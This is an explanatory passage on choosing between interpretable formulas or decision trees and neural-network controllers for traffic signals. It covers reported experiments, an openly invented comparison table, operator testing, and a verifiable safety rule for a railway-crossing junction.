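Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, describe another possible way to balance interpretability and performance. They use a language model to propose formulas that score each phase, meaning each set of movements that can have a green light together. The phase with the highest score gets the green light. All junctions share one formula, with small adjustments for each phase at each junction. A program rejects formulas that break basic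 principles, for example by lowering a phase's score when more vehicles are waiting for it. At one junction in Hangzhou, the average travel time was 84.0 with the formula, 86.0 with the neural network it came from and 104.0 with MaxPressure.

Xie and colleagues' experiments also show why the city shouldn't choose a policy for its fidelity. Across 175 combinations of network, location and traffic, formulas selected only for agreement with the networks made average travel times 14.1% longer than the networks did. Formulas selected only for travel time made them 12.8% shorter, although they agreed with the networks less often (on 55% of decisions, compared with 68%). The results varied widely, and even the formulas selected for travel time did worse than the networks in 59 of the 175 cases.

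The city also has to choose what to measure. *SymLight* (2025) warns that the reward used in training often differs from the measures that traffic authorities require. The average queue could be short even while drivers on one side street wait ten minutes, so the city should check the longest waits too.

Suppose the city tests each candidate at all seven junctions together and gets these invented results. The trees were trained as a team, as in HYDRAVIPER. The last column shows how often operators correctly predicted the next light change.

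| Policy | Tests or terms on the whole road | Average queue, normal traffic | Average queue, one lane closed | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared formula | 4 | 24.0 | 31.0 | 85% |
| Trees of depth three | 49 | 22.0 | 34.0 | 82% |
| Pruned trees | 84 | 20.5 | 27.0 | 74% |
| Trees of depth six | 441 | 20.0 | 26.0 | 48% |
| Neural networks | – | 19.0 | 25.0 | 45% |

A plot of queue length against tree size flattens after the pruned trees, which have 84 tests. Going from 49 tests to 84 shortens the queue in normal traffic by 1.5 vehicles, while going from 84 to 441 shortens it by only another 0.5. If the city decided beforehand to accept queues up to 10% longer than the networks', the limits would be 20.9 vehicles in normal traffic and 27.5 with a lane closed. Both the pruned trees and the trees of depth six meet these limits, but the pruned trees are the better choice because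 operators predict the larger trees hardly better than the networks.

The city should still check whether reading the trees helps operators do their job. It could simulate faults, such as a sensor that reports an empty road when 20 vehicles are waiting, and compare operators who see the trees with operators who see only the traffic. It should measure how many faults they catch, how many good decisions they override, and how long the queues become with operators and agents working together. If operators do equally well with the neural networks, their needs don't justify longer queues, though the engineer may still have a reason to prefer the trees.

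### When a bad action is irreversible

A poor decision at an ordinary junction usually causes some delay, and the agent can correct it at the next change of lights. But if one of the seven junctions has a railway crossing, and its agent decides when vehicles may drive onto the track, a poor decision could cause a collision. No reduction in delay would make up for that, so the average queue is no longer a sufficient basis for the choice.

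Testing alone can't make the crossing safe enough. An agent that decides every ten seconds makes about 3.2 million decisions a year, so one dangerous decision in a million would mean about three a year. Even if the city simulated 3 million independent decisions and saw no dangerous ones, it could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about one in a million. An operator couldn't check a decision every ten seconds, and an explanation given after a collision would come too late to prevent it.

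The city should therefore put a simple rule between the agent and the lights. The rule could, for example, keep the road closed unless the sensors confirm that no train is approaching and that there is room for the vehicles on the other side. Engineers can check this rule for every combination of sensor readings, including failures, and the agent can choose only actions that the rule permits. A neural network could then control the rest of the junction's behaviour without being able to send vehicles in front of a train, as long as the sensors work or their failures are detected.

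If engineers can't express the danger in a separate rule, the whole policy at that junction has to be small enough to verify. The city might then use a tree of depth three there, even though it makes queues longer than the 10% limit allows. It should also keep branches that deal with rare emergencies, even if removing them doesn't change the average queue. Either solution will sometimes hold back traffic that the original agent would have released, so the city has to retest all seven junctions together.
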